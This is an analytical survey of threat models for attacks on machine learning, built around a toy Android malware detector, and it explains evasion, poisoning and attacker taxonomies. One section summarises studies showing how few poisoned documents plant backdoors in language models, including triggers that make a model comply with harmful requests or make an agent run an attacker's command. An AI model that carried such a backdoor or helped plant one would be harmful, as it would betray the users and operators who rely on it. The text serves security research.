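The attacker may not need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which she submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make a classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and so make this attack easier. In Biggio and Roli's notation, her budget is zero but she chooses D_c, the set of starting samples. Their formula takes these samples as given, although it matters a lot who picks them.

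Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the importance of an error depends on how easily an attacker can find it, repeat it and reuse it on other models, and that a defender should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attacks will occur. In one comparison he cites, a defended model is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1 percent of the time. One advantage of distance budgets is that different laboratories can measure the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant these budgets as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to realistic ones. As of 2018, the solutions did not appear to have done so.

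### Changes that have to produce a working program

Limiting the number of changed features has a similar problem, though it looks more natural for malware. The attacker can calculate which features she would like to change, but she has to submit a program, and there may be no working program with exactly those features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers the classifier works on, from the problem space, which contains the actual apps, documents or images.

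They ask anyone who designs an attack to specify four things about the problem space: which transformations are available (for instance, adding code but not removing it), what the object must still do afterwards, what would make it look plausible to a human analyst, and what processing the changes must survive before the object reaches the classifier. The attacker on the toy detector would fail the last requirement if the detector's maker removed unused code before scoring an app, because her libraries would disappear and her score would go back to 2.5.

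Real changes also have side effects. A simpler piece of malware that sends text messages but downloads nothing, (1,0,0,0), has a score of 1.0. Adding the advertising library should lower this to −0.5. But if the library fetches its adverts by downloading code after installation, adding it also sets x₂ to 1, and the score returns to 1.0. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the finished object as x + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects of making that change to a real object. The attacker often can't calculate η in advance, and it may help or hurt her.

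They prove that an attack in the problem space can succeed only if one can succeed in the feature space within the limits that real objects impose. If the attacker can produce every permitted change of features in a real object, as she more or less can with the pixels of an image, a successful feature-space attack also guarantees one in the problem space. She usually can't do this with software, so testing only with altered feature vectors may produce evasions that nobody could carry out.

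The error can go in the other direction too, as Pierazzi and colleagues showed with an attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that uses a weighted sum like the toy detector. Their attacker, who has perfect knowledge, takes working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserts them into malware behind conditions that are always false, but that are hard to identify as false through program analysis. They also attacked a hardened version of DREBIN, co-designed by Biggio, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

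The data consisted of about 170,000 apps. Pierazzi and colleagues tried to disguise the malicious apps in the test set that each detector had caught, 5,330 for the plain detector and 4,108 for the hardened one. Every disguised app got past both detectors, and most took less than 100 seconds to modify. The 100 percent success rate excludes apps on which the transplanting software crashed, which they attributed to bugs in a research prototype.

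The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, usually more than 50. But a single transplant can change many features at once, and the resulting apps were about as inconspicuous as those that evaded the plain detector. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by the size of the change in feature space overestimates how robust the hardened detector is. Grosse and colleagues' earlier attack using Android malware, which Pierazzi and colleagues consider less realistic, stopped at 20 added features. A cap like that could well make a hardened detector look safe against an attacker who would add more.

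Knowing what the attacker can't do still helps a defender. If the attacker can only add features, the defender can use a classifier whose score never falls when features are added. For the toy detector, this means having no negative weights. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attempt at this for Windows malware that reduced the detection rate by 13 percent on average and raised many false alarms. They also point out that an attacker could add a little malicious code to a harmless app, but leave open whether this would work.

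### Percentages and counts of poisoned data

Researchers have usually expressed the poisoning budget as a percentage of the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning that Biggio and Roli co-wrote, uses p for the percentage of poisoned data. This measure makes large language models seem hard to attack, because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text. One earlier study had the attacker control 0.1 percent of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

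Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size they tested to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were too few. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

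The backdoor should have been much weaker in the largest model if the percentage mattered most. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean data. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). This backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

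The number 250 is less general than the finding that the count of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and no model above 13 billion parameters. They didn't check whether the backdoors would survive the further training usually used to turn a raw model into an assistant, and in one experiment more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that affects how it uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share, but the attack needed more poisoned examples than in Souly and colleagues' tests.

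The share of poisoned data still matters for keeping the backdoor secret. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. With too few, the model misbehaves all the time and a defender can catch it without knowing the trigger. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor, but no more than there are clean ones, and describing that range takes both a count and a percentage.

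In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open by testing a more complex behaviour and realistic further training. Their backdoor makes an agent, a model that operates a computer, run an attacker's command when a trigger appears, and it survived further training on clean data. When 0.1 percent of the original training text was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

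Hu and colleagues state the budget as a share, but they trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so each share gave every model the same number of poisoned tokens. We therefore can't tell from comparing the model sizes whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters. At their lowest budget, 0.0005 percent or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still produced the command some of the time. That budget is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues.

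The trigger in those results was ordinary text that can turn up on the victim's computer by itself, so the attacker changes nothing at test time. Hu and colleagues also tried a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. That trigger worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts for the largest model. Biggio and Roli would call both attacks causative, although the more successful one needs access only to the training data.

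Like a count of features, a count of documents doesn't measure the attacker's work. She can post text on web pages, but whoever builds the dataset decides which pages to include. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a poisoned page has a 0.13 percent chance of entering the training data. At that rate, she would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 included. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as feasible with automated posting.

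### Attackers who change the model itself

These budgets all limit changes to data, and the definition of capability also covers only data, since influence concerns training and test data and Φ is a set of altered samples. Biggio and Roli therefore put backdoors under training data when they sort the main attacks by goal and capability. But they describe a backdoor attacker who alters an already trained network and publishes it, hoping others will build it into their products, which doesn't require her to change anyone's training data.

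In the toy detector, the poisoned backdoor worked by lowering the map library's weight to −3.0. An attacker who can edit the file with the five parameters can set that weight directly. She has no samples to alter, so D_c is empty and the formula contains no options for her to choose from. One could extend Φ to include changes to w, but w already appears in θ as something she may or may not know, and knowing the parameters is different from being able to overwrite them.

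Cinà and colleagues partly close this gap by counting some control over the learning process as poisoning. They describe a customer who lacks the computing power to train a model, so he sends his data to an outside company he can't fully trust. The company controls the whole training procedure, so it can poison the model even if his data is clean. Later classifications also cover such attackers. Papernot and colleagues include tampering with the learning algorithm, and NIST lists control of the model as a separate capability.

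The company in this example is limited by the customer's ability to measure the finished model's accuracy on data he kept back. With the toy detector, he would notice the altered weight only if that data included malware with the map library, because the detector would probably classify every other kind of app in his collection as it did before.

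## Papernot and colleagues' rankings of attackers

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge and capability separately. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already tried to combine the two into a single measure of strength for attacks on deep neural networks, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They ranked five attackers from strongest to weakest and four goals from easiest to hardest. *SoK*, their 2018 survey, adds two rankings, one for attacks on finished models and one for attacks on training.

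### Four goals and five attackers

The easiest of the four goals is confidence reduction, which means making a classifier less sure of its answer. Misclassification is harder because the answer has to change to some other class. For targeted misclassification, the attacker has to produce an input that the classifier puts in a class of her choice, such as a pattern of speckles that it reads as a 3. For source/target misclassification, she also has to start from a specific input, such as an image of a 7 to which she adds speckles until the classifier reads it as a 3. Biggio and Roli declined to follow this use of "targeted" because it clashes with the older use.

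Sometimes the attacker only needs to achieve the easiest goal. In their survey, Papernot and colleagues mention intrusion detectors that raise an alarm only when their confidence is above a threshold. Suppose an app store uses the toy detector this way, blocking only apps that score above 2. The attacker's app scores 2.5, and adding the advertising library lowers its score to 1.0. The detector still classifies the app as malware, but the store lets it through.

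Papernot and colleagues describe the five attackers as loosely ordered. They consider only attacks at test time and leave out tampering with training.

| Attacker, strongest first | What she has | On the toy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The complete network, the original training data and the training algorithm | Has the formula and the maker's labeled apps |
| Architecture | The complete network | Has the formula |
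| Training data | A dataset similar to the original | Collects apps and trains her own classifier |
| Oracle | The network's answers to inputs she chooses | Submits apps and sees the verdicts |
| Samples | Inputs and answers that she didn't choose | Sees the verdicts on other people's apps |

Two of these names can mislead. "Architecture" usually means the layout of a network, such as the number and type of its layers, but Papernot and colleagues include the weights, so an attacker with the "architecture" has a working copy of the target. Their taxonomy has no category for an attacker who knows the layout but not the weights. For the strongest attacker, "training data" means the maker's own data, but for the attacker who has nothing else, it means similar data she collected herself.

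The oracle and samples attackers have counterparts in cryptography. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker picks messages and sees them encrypted, so she can change one letter and see how the result changes. In a known-plaintext attack, she has some messages and their encrypted versions but didn't choose them. An oracle attacker can likewise change one feature of an app and see whether the verdict changes, while a samples attacker has only the apps other people submitted. Papernot and colleagues expect samples to be useful only in very large quantities. They also suggest describing an oracle attacker more precisely by the number or rate of queries she can make.

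Papernot and colleagues' own attack shows how much an attacker can do with the weights alone. It calculates how strongly each input feature affects each output, then changes the few features that move the answer most towards the class the attacker wants. They demonstrate this on a tiny network that should output 1 only if both its inputs round to 1. For the inputs 1 and 0.37, the network gives 0.11, which rounds to the right answer, 0. The output is very sensitive to the second input here, and raising that input to 0.43 moves the output to 0.95, although the right answer is still 0. Against LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer 97.1 percent of the time. It changed about 4 percent of the pixels on average and took less than a second per image.

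The attack didn't use the training data, so for these four goals the strongest attacker seems to have little advantage over one who has only the network.

### The survey's two rankings

In their survey, Papernot and colleagues separate the architecture from the parameters and add attacks on training. They call the stage at which a trained model handles new inputs "inference."

| Stage | Level, weakest first | What the attacker has or does |
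|---|---|---|
| Inference | Pipeline | Reaches the model only through the system around it |
| Inference | Model | Gives the model its inputs directly |
| Inference | Architecture | Knows the algorithm and structure |
| Inference | Parameters | Knows the weights |
| Inference | Architecture and parameters | Knows both |
| Training | Read | Sees a summary, a part or all of the training data |
| Training | Injection | Adds samples to the training data |
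| Training | Modification | Changes the training data directly |
| Training | Logic corruption | Tampers with the learning algorithm |

Papernot and colleagues don't explicitly define the levels "pipeline" and "model". The descriptions here follow their table of published attacks, which separates attackers who can feed inputs directly into the model from those who can act only on something earlier, such as the scene in front of a camera.

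Papernot and colleagues rank reading the training data as an attack on training, even though it changes nothing, because the attacker can train a surrogate model on the data and test her inputs there before submitting them. In the 2015 taxonomy, an attacker who did this counted as attacking a finished model, but the survey's ranking of attacks on inference has no level for her.

The harm from injection or modification depends on how much of the data the attacker controls, which the ranking leaves out. The survey cites a result by Kearns and Li for an attacker who can modify a share β of the training data. No learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε against her unless

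β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

To keep the error rate at 10 percent, the share must be at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. This limit assumes the worst possible changes, and cruder attacks have to change more of the data. To degrade a support vector machine, Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40 percent of the labels when they chose them at random, and about 30 percent when they started with the samples the model classified with the highest confidence.

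Papernot and colleagues put logic corruption at the top of their training ranking and call attackers who can do it very powerful and difficult to defend against. An outside company that trains a model for a customer has this capability. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that the customer can't count on catching a dishonest company by testing the finished model. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature scheme, a method that lets only the holder of a secret key produce valid signatures. Someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to detect this backdoor. For certain algorithms that learn from random features, the trainer can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the architecture, the weights and the training data. The paper calls these results black-box and white-box undetectability,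 using the labels to describe the access of the person looking for the backdoor, not the attacker's.

### Trust and the data pipeline

A defender can't tell from the rankings which attackers to expect. That depends partly on whom the defender trusts, and the survey adds a trust model that was not in Papernot and colleagues' 2016 preprint. The model has four kinds of actor, and the defender may trust each one fully, partially or not at all. Papernot and colleagues illustrate the four kinds with a company that uses face recognition for logins.

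| Actor | In the login example | With the toy detector | What a hostile one could do to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The IT organisation that deploys the system | The app store | Read or change the apps it supplies for training |
| System provider | The software vendor | The firm that builds the detector | Corrupt the learning algorithm |
| Consumer | The employees who log in | People who download apps | See which apps the detector passes |
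| Outsider | Anyone else who can reach the system or influence its inputs | Developers who submit apps | Submit disguised malware, or inject training data if the firm retrains on submissions |

Papernot and colleagues don't recommend a particular trust model, but trust affects how they describe attacks. In 2016, they said only that an attacker might tamper with the learning algorithm. The 2018 version adds that this is sometimes easy for someone who colludes with an untrusted part of the training system, and that the person injecting data may be a malicious user. Trust also separates two similar-looking goals. An owner who doesn't trust the model's users wants to keep its parameters confidential, as with financial market systems, while users who don't trust the owner want to keep their data from the owner and perhaps from one another, which is common in medicine.

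In both versions of the survey, Papernot and colleagues treat the whole data pipeline as open to attack. They say earlier threat models covered learning algorithms in isolation. In a self-driving car, for example, a camera photographs a traffic sign, software turns the photograph into numbers between 0 and 1, the model turns those into class probabilities, and the car brakes or drives on. An attacker could interfere with the data collection, the model or its output.

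If an attacker interferes early in the pipeline, her changes have to survive everything that happens before the data reaches the model. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed the printouts and found that an object recogniser still misclassified them. Papernot and colleagues conclude that attacks on physical objects often require larger changes. Attackers who poison training data face the same problem. Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise computer worms from network traffic. They inserted noise into the worms' traffic before Polygraph processed it, and the program learned patterns that had little to do with how the worms behaved.

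Neither ranking has a clear place for attacks on the output. An attacker who can change the toy detector's verdict from "malware" to "harmless" on its way to the app store doesn't need the formula, the training apps or any libraries.

### Whether the rankings hold

A ranking would be most useful to a defender if each attacker could do everything the weaker ones can, because a defence that stopped one attacker would then stop all the weaker ones too. So we call one attacker at least as strong as another if she can do everything the other can. Two attackers are not comparable if each can do something the other can't.

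Some parts of the rankings pass this test. An attacker who knows the architecture and the parameters is at least as strong as one who knows only one of them. For evasion, an attacker with an exact copy of the model is at least as strong as an oracle attacker, because she can query her copy as often as she likes.

But the 2015 taxonomy also ranks the training-data attacker above the oracle attacker, although either can be stronger, depending on the quality of the data and the number of queries allowed. Suppose an attacker can add two of a hundred libraries to her app, and only the advertising and map libraries together will get it past the toy detector. If she has good training data, she can fit a copy of the detector, see that these two libraries lower the score most, and succeed with her first submission. An oracle attacker who sees only verdicts learns nothing from adding libraries one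 at a time, and trying ten random pairs gives her about a 1 in 500 chance of success. But if the training data is misleading, the attacker who relies on it picks the wrong pair and cannot check her choice, while an oracle attacker with unlimited queries will find the right pair after at most 4,950 attempts.

The number of queries also matters for the samples attacker. Someone who has recorded a million verdicts on other people's apps may well know more about the detector than someone who can submit ten apps of her own.

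The survey's inference ranking places knowing the parameters above knowing the architecture, but neither is at least as strong as the other. The five numbers in the toy detector's formula are of little use to an attacker who doesn't know that they belong to a weighted sum. Knowing about the weighted sum, however, lets an attacker estimate the numbers from data.

The training ranking has the same problem. A spammer can send mail that a filter will learn from, but she can't read the rest of the filter's training data. Someone with a leaked copy of that data can read all of it but can't add to it. The order may have looked natural because, in the survey, the studies of altered training inputs assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training set, so any attacker in them who can inject data can also read the training set.

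Even an attacker capable of logic corruption may be unable to read the training data, although the survey ranks reading it as the weakest attack on training. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) describe an attacker who has altered the training code that computes the loss. She can't see or modify the training data, watch her code run or get hold of the finished model. Her code creates poisoned inputs during training and adjusts the process so that the model does well on both its ordinary task and the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that the resulting backdoors are strictly more powerful than earlier ones, and that some work without any change to the input at test time.

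Other attackers could be placed at either end of a ranking. Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on glasses frames that made a face recogniser misidentify the wearer. Papernot and colleagues list this attack as white-box in their table of attacks, but note that the attacker reaches the model only through the pipeline. Her extensive knowledge of the model puts her near the top of the inference ranking, but her access puts her at the bottom. The table can record both because it has separate columns for knowledge of the model, access to its inputs and outputs, and access to training data.

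The rankings combine all of these because Papernot and colleagues use "capability" for information as well as actions. In the 2015 paper, one axis of the taxonomy chart is called "adversarial capabilities", and the arrow beside it is labeled "decreasing knowledge". Biggio and Roli use "capability" only for which data the attacker can influence and how far she can change it. The 2015 taxonomy sets no such limits for any of its five attackers.

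An attacker's strength also depends on her goal. The survey calls stealing a model trivial in a white-box attack, since the attacker already has the parameters. The goals don't form a strict sequence either. An attacker who makes a classifier label a 7 as a 3 with high confidence has achieved source/target misclassification, the hardest of the four goals, without reducing the classifier's confidence.

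### The same attacker under different labels

The survey defines an attack as white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its original training data. An attack by someone who has the training data but has never seen the model is therefore white-box. Biggio and Roli would call this attack gray-box, their label for partial knowledge of any kind. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, also has a middle category, grey-box, for attacks in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, or has similar training data but not the exact weights.

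| What the attacker has | Papernot and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | *Beyond Vulnerabilities* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original training data | White-box | Gray-box | Grey-box |
| Similar data that she collected | Black-box, in the 2016 preprint | Gray-box if she knows the features, otherwise black-box | Grey-box |
| The network's layout but not its weights | White-box | Gray-box | Grey-box |
| Only answers to her queries | Black-box | Gray-box if she knows the features, otherwise black-box | Black-box |

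The survey's table of attacks doesn't seem to follow the survey's definition. It lists three evasion papers as black-box, although it also shows their attackers as having access to training data. All of its white-box entries describe attackers without the training data.

The 2016 preprint suggests an explanation. In it, Papernot and colleagues treat knowledge of the original training data as white-box, but describe black-box attackers as able to query the model or collect a surrogate dataset. According to the survey, one of the three papers, Šrndić and Laskov's study of PDF malware, relied on surrogate data. If the table's training data column also covers surrogate data, the table and the definition may be consistent. But readers then can't tell from the table which attackers had the target's real training data and which had only similar data.

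Other researchers had noticed that papers use "black box" inconsistently. Suciu and colleagues give the example of one paper whose black-box attacker knows the full set of features and another whose black-box attacker has only the raw data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out the same inconsistency and says papers should specify how much access the attacker has and who moves first. A white-box attack implies that the defender moves first, so the defence has to withstand attacks designed by someone who has seen it. Neither of Papernot and colleagues' classifications includes the order of moves.

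### When the best-informed attacker fails

Suppose an attacker has the toy detector's formula and all the apps its maker trained it on. She is at the top of both the 2015 taxonomy and the survey's inference ranking. She can add the advertising library to her malware, but the company that supplies the map library checks every developer and turns her down, so she can't write x₄. Her knowledge only lets her work out in advance that the lowest score she can reach is 1.0 and that the detector will catch her every time.

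Another attacker knows nothing about the detector but can get both libraries. She adds everything she can find, hoping some of it helps, and her app passes with a score of −0.2. She is far below the attacker who failed in both rankings.

Papernot and colleagues do consider limits on the attacker's changes when they discuss attack design. In the survey, their formula for finding an altered input requires the result to be valid, and they note that with malware it is easier to change a few features than to change all of them slightly. But these limits don't affect an attacker's rank. Suciu and colleagues make the features an attacker can change a separate dimension of their model. They point out that features she can read but not change may cancel the effect of the ones she changes. This happens to the attacker without the map library, whose text messages and downloads add 3.5 to her score while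 the advertising library takes off only 1.5.

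## The FAIL model of features, algorithm, instances and leverage

Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model describes an attacker on four dimensions instead of ranking her: the features she knows, the algorithm she works with, the instances (training examples) she has, and her leverage, which is the set of features she can modify. It can therefore describe an attacker who knows everything about the toy detector but can't add the map library. Such an attacker has no proper place in Papernot and colleagues' rankings.

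The FAIL model was designed to fit the way companies protect security products. Earlier research on weaker attackers mostly assumed that they didn't know the target's algorithm. But a commercial malware detector may combine a publicly known type of model with private data and a mixture of known and undisclosed features. An attacker may work out that the detector looks at the system calls a program makes without learning that it also uses a reputation score for each file.

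In their conference slides, Suciu and colleagues use the example of DREBIN, the Android malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked. Its training data is public, and an attacker can guess that it uses a linear support vector machine. Some of its features come from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its permissions. Others come from an analysis of the app's code, and an attacker may not know these or may find them hard to change. Suciu and colleagues claim in the slides that existing models can't capture partial knowledge of features or partial leverage, which is too strong. Biggio and Roli's model includes X̂ for incomplete knowledge of the features and Φ for limits on changes, although X̂ doesn't show which features the attacker is missing.

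### Readable and writable features

FAIL defines two of its dimensions as sets of features and the other two as things the attacker uses to build a surrogate model.

| Dimension | Symbol | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Features | R = {xᵢ in x : xᵢ is readable} | The features she knows |
| Algorithm | A′ | The learning algorithm she uses to prepare the attack |
| Instances | S′ | The labeled training examples available to her |
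| Leverage | W = {xᵢ in x : xᵢ is writable} | The features she can modify |

The target has algorithm A and training set S*. An attacker with full knowledge has A′ = A and S′ = S*, and R, the set of features she knows, contains every feature. If she also has full leverage, W, the set of features she can modify, contains every feature too. An attacker with less knowledge trains a surrogate with A′ on S′, using only the features in R, and hopes that what works on the surrogate also works on the target. Her surrogate measures the wrong things if she lacks some of the features, and if she lacks some of the instances, it may have gaps that the target doesn't have, which she may then exploit.

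Suppose one attacker knows all four features of the toy detector but can't get the map library. Another could easily add the library but doesn't know that the detector checks for it. Both start with the app (1,1,0,0), which scores 2.5.

| | Knows about the map library but can't add it | Can add the map library but doesn't know it counts |
|---|---|---|
| R | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| W | x₃ | x₃, x₄ |
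| The app she ends up with | (1,1,1,0) | (1,1,1,0) |
| Its score on her copy | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Its score on the detector | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attacker who doesn't know about x₄ trains her copy on three features. If harmless apps with the advertising library nearly always have the map library too, her copy combines the two effects and gives the advertising library a weight of about −1.5 − 1.2 = −2.7. Adding that library seems to be enough, so she stops there, but the detector flags her app. The attacker who can't add the map library has an accurate copy and knows beforehand that she will fail.

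Both attackers end up with the same app, so a defender who receives it can't tell which of them sent it. *SHERLOC* (2026), a study that tries to infer an attacker's knowledge, capability and goal from her attacks, shows more generally that different attackers can produce identical attacks. If the target is a polynomial model, though, several attacks on different inputs can provide more evidence.

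The difference still matters to the defender. If the list of features leaks, the attacker who had overlooked the map library gets through with her next app, while the one who can't add it is no better off. If the library's supplier refuses to deal with either attacker, both fail permanently.

### The three-part scheme of 2014

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used a coarser scheme in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. They rated the attacker's knowledge of the features, the training set and the classifier separately as high or low, which gives eight scenarios. Knowledge is high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage, but Šrndić and Laskov admit that they have no strict criterion for this.

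Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFRATE, an online service that detects malicious PDF files. It uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees and reports the percentage of trees that vote "malicious". A technical report described 135 of the forest's 202 features. They could change 68 of these 135, and could only increase 33 of those 68. In FAIL's terms, the readable set R had 135 features and the writable set W had 68. Šrndić and Laskov's own scheme counts both reading and modifying features as knowledge of the features.

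Šrndić and Laskov disguised 100 malicious files, nearly all of which had started with a score of 100 percent. An attacker who knew only the features could lower the median score to about 33 percent with the better of two attacks. One who also had the training data and the right algorithm could lower it to about 28 percent. They concluded that knowledge of the features helps most, because an attacker can find adequate substitutes for the rest. However, they tested only the four scenarios with high knowledge of the features, since they knew of no techniques for the others, so their conclusion rests on how little the other knowledge added.

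They also compared the score the attacker expected with the one she got. With the right algorithm but substitute training data, her disguised files had a median score of 18 percent on her own copy of PDFRATE and 37 percent on PDFRATE itself. With the original training data, the two medians were 29 and 28 percent. Suciu and colleagues measure this gap for every attacker they simulate.

### Designing an experiment

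To turn the four dimensions into experiments, Suciu and colleagues provide a questionnaire. Each answer suggests a weaker attacker whom a tester could simulate.

| Dimension | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features could the defender keep secret? Could the attacker get their exact values? | A company derives some features with its own analysis tool |
| Algorithm | Does she know the class of algorithm? Are the training algorithm and the parameters secret? | She knows that the target is a neural network but not its layout |
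| Instances | Does she know all or part of the training set? Does she have enough data to train a robust classifier? | A malware detector learns from private samples |
| Leverage | Which features can she modify? What side effects do the changes have? | A watermark stops her from changing part of an image |

Side effects are easy to underestimate. For one of Šrndić and Laskov's PDF files, the attack program specified an author name with a length of 0 but also with two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. No file can meet both requirements, and the finished one had an author name 11 characters long.

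Secrecy and leverage also interact. An attacker can change a feature she doesn't know about, because many features depend on one another. In an example from Suciu and colleagues, someone who posts tweets to change how often certain words appear also changes the total number of tweets.

Suciu and colleagues add three kinds of constraint that depend on the attack. Success constraints set out what the attacker must achieve. Defence constraints keep her attack from triggering known defences, and budget constraints limit her resources, such as the number of poisoned samples or of queries to the target. For the toy detector, she might need a score of 0 or less without adding so many libraries that a reviewer becomes suspicious or submitting more than ten apps. The boundaries between these kinds aren't firm. They first use the target's loss of overall performance as an example of a defence constraint,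 then list it as a success constraint for their own attack.

### What published threat models left unstated

Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to examine nine published attacks, five at test time and four on training. For each dimension, they asked whether the threat model states the attacker's limits and whether the attack's researchers tested it along that dimension. Their answers add up to the following totals.

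| Dimension | Attacks with stated limits | Attacks with no stated limits | Attacks for which it is irrelevant | Attacks tested along it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Instances | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Leverage | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Researchers had tested seven of the nine attacks against differences in the algorithm, but only two against missing features. They had tested none on all four dimensions. For six, they didn't specify leverage, which usually meant they implicitly assumed that the attacker could change every feature. For example, the threat model for a well-known evasion attack by Carlini and Wagner specifies that the attacker knows the network and its parameters, but doesn't mention that the attacker must also know every pixel and be able to change it.

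An unstated assumption can still be reasonable. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, as Biggio and Roli point out, and someone who uploads an image file can usually change all of them. But a paper about malware can leave out the same assumptions, which may well be false there, and the omission looks no different to the reader.

The coding also involves judgement. In *Technical Report*, a longer version of the paper, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) explain every entry. The two versions differ on one entry, a poisoning attack on neural networks. The conference version lists it as having no stated leverage, while the longer one lists limits that were stated but not tested. Suciu and colleagues also fault a backdoor study for not testing a case where features are hidden from the attacker, although the attacker in that study trains the model on the victim's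 behalf. They justify this by pointing to cryptographic tools that could hide the data even from whoever does the training, but that seems a lot to expect of a study about ordinary outsourcing.

Suciu and colleagues asked two other questions about four published defences. For each FAIL dimension, they asked whether the defence keeps something secret and whether it makes the system harder to attack. None of the four relied on hiding the algorithm. Feature squeezing, which simplifies inputs before they reach the model (by reducing the colours in an image, for instance), was the only one to hide features or restrict leverage. RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", removes training samples that make the model worse. Suciu and colleagues say that RONI relies on a secret training set, but that nobody had evaluated it against an attacker who knows enough about everything else.

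### Evasion with incomplete knowledge

Suciu and colleagues then tested how much each dimension matters. For evasion, they used JSMA, Papernot and colleagues' 2015 attack, which changes the few pixels that most influence the output. They ran 100 attacks in each of 11 settings against a small network with three convolutional layers that classified 98.95 percent of handwritten digits correctly.

The evaluation uses two measures of attack success. Perceived success is the share of attacks that fool the attacker's own model, and it is the only measure she can see before she submits anything. The second measure is the share that would fool the target if she submitted every attack.

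| What limits the attacker | Perceived success | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Features: 32% hidden, according to the paper | 67% | 3% |
| Features: 62% hidden, according to the paper | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm: her network has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm: some of her layers have half as many neurons | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 70% of the target's training images | 93% | 18% |
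| Instances: 80% of them plus other images, 45,000 in total | 90% | 18% |
| Instances: 80% of them plus other images, 50,000 in total | 96% | 19% |
| Leverage: she can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: she can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage: she can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Suciu and colleagues hid features from the attacker by cropping a border three or six pixels wide from her images. They compare this to attacking a self-driving car without knowing how wide its camera's view is. In one setting, the attacker expected two thirds of her attacks to work, but only 3 percent did.

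The paper's two percentages for hidden features are probably the shares of pixels the attacker could still see. Otherwise, she did better with more pixels hidden, which would be odd. The digit images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so removing a three-pixel frame leaves 62 percent of the pixels, and removing a six-pixel frame leaves 33 percent. The slides by Suciu and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows the central 30 to 40 percent of the pixels. Under either reading, hardly any of her attacks worked.

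Papernot and colleagues had claimed that the surrogate's architecture makes little difference to an attacker's success. Suciu and colleagues say their results contradict this, because attacks succeeded on the target 10 percent of the time with the shallower network and 20 percent with the narrower one. With 100 attacks in each setting, that difference is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The studies differ more in their overall success rates, which were above 80 percent in the earlier study.

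Suciu and colleagues attribute the higher rates to how the earlier attacker built her training set. She didn't extend it at random, and her surrogate came out closer to the target. They note in the longer version of their paper that she extended the set by querying the target with artificial inputs. The attackers in the table could not query the target. The two studies therefore tested attackers who differed in query access, and FAIL has no dimension for that.

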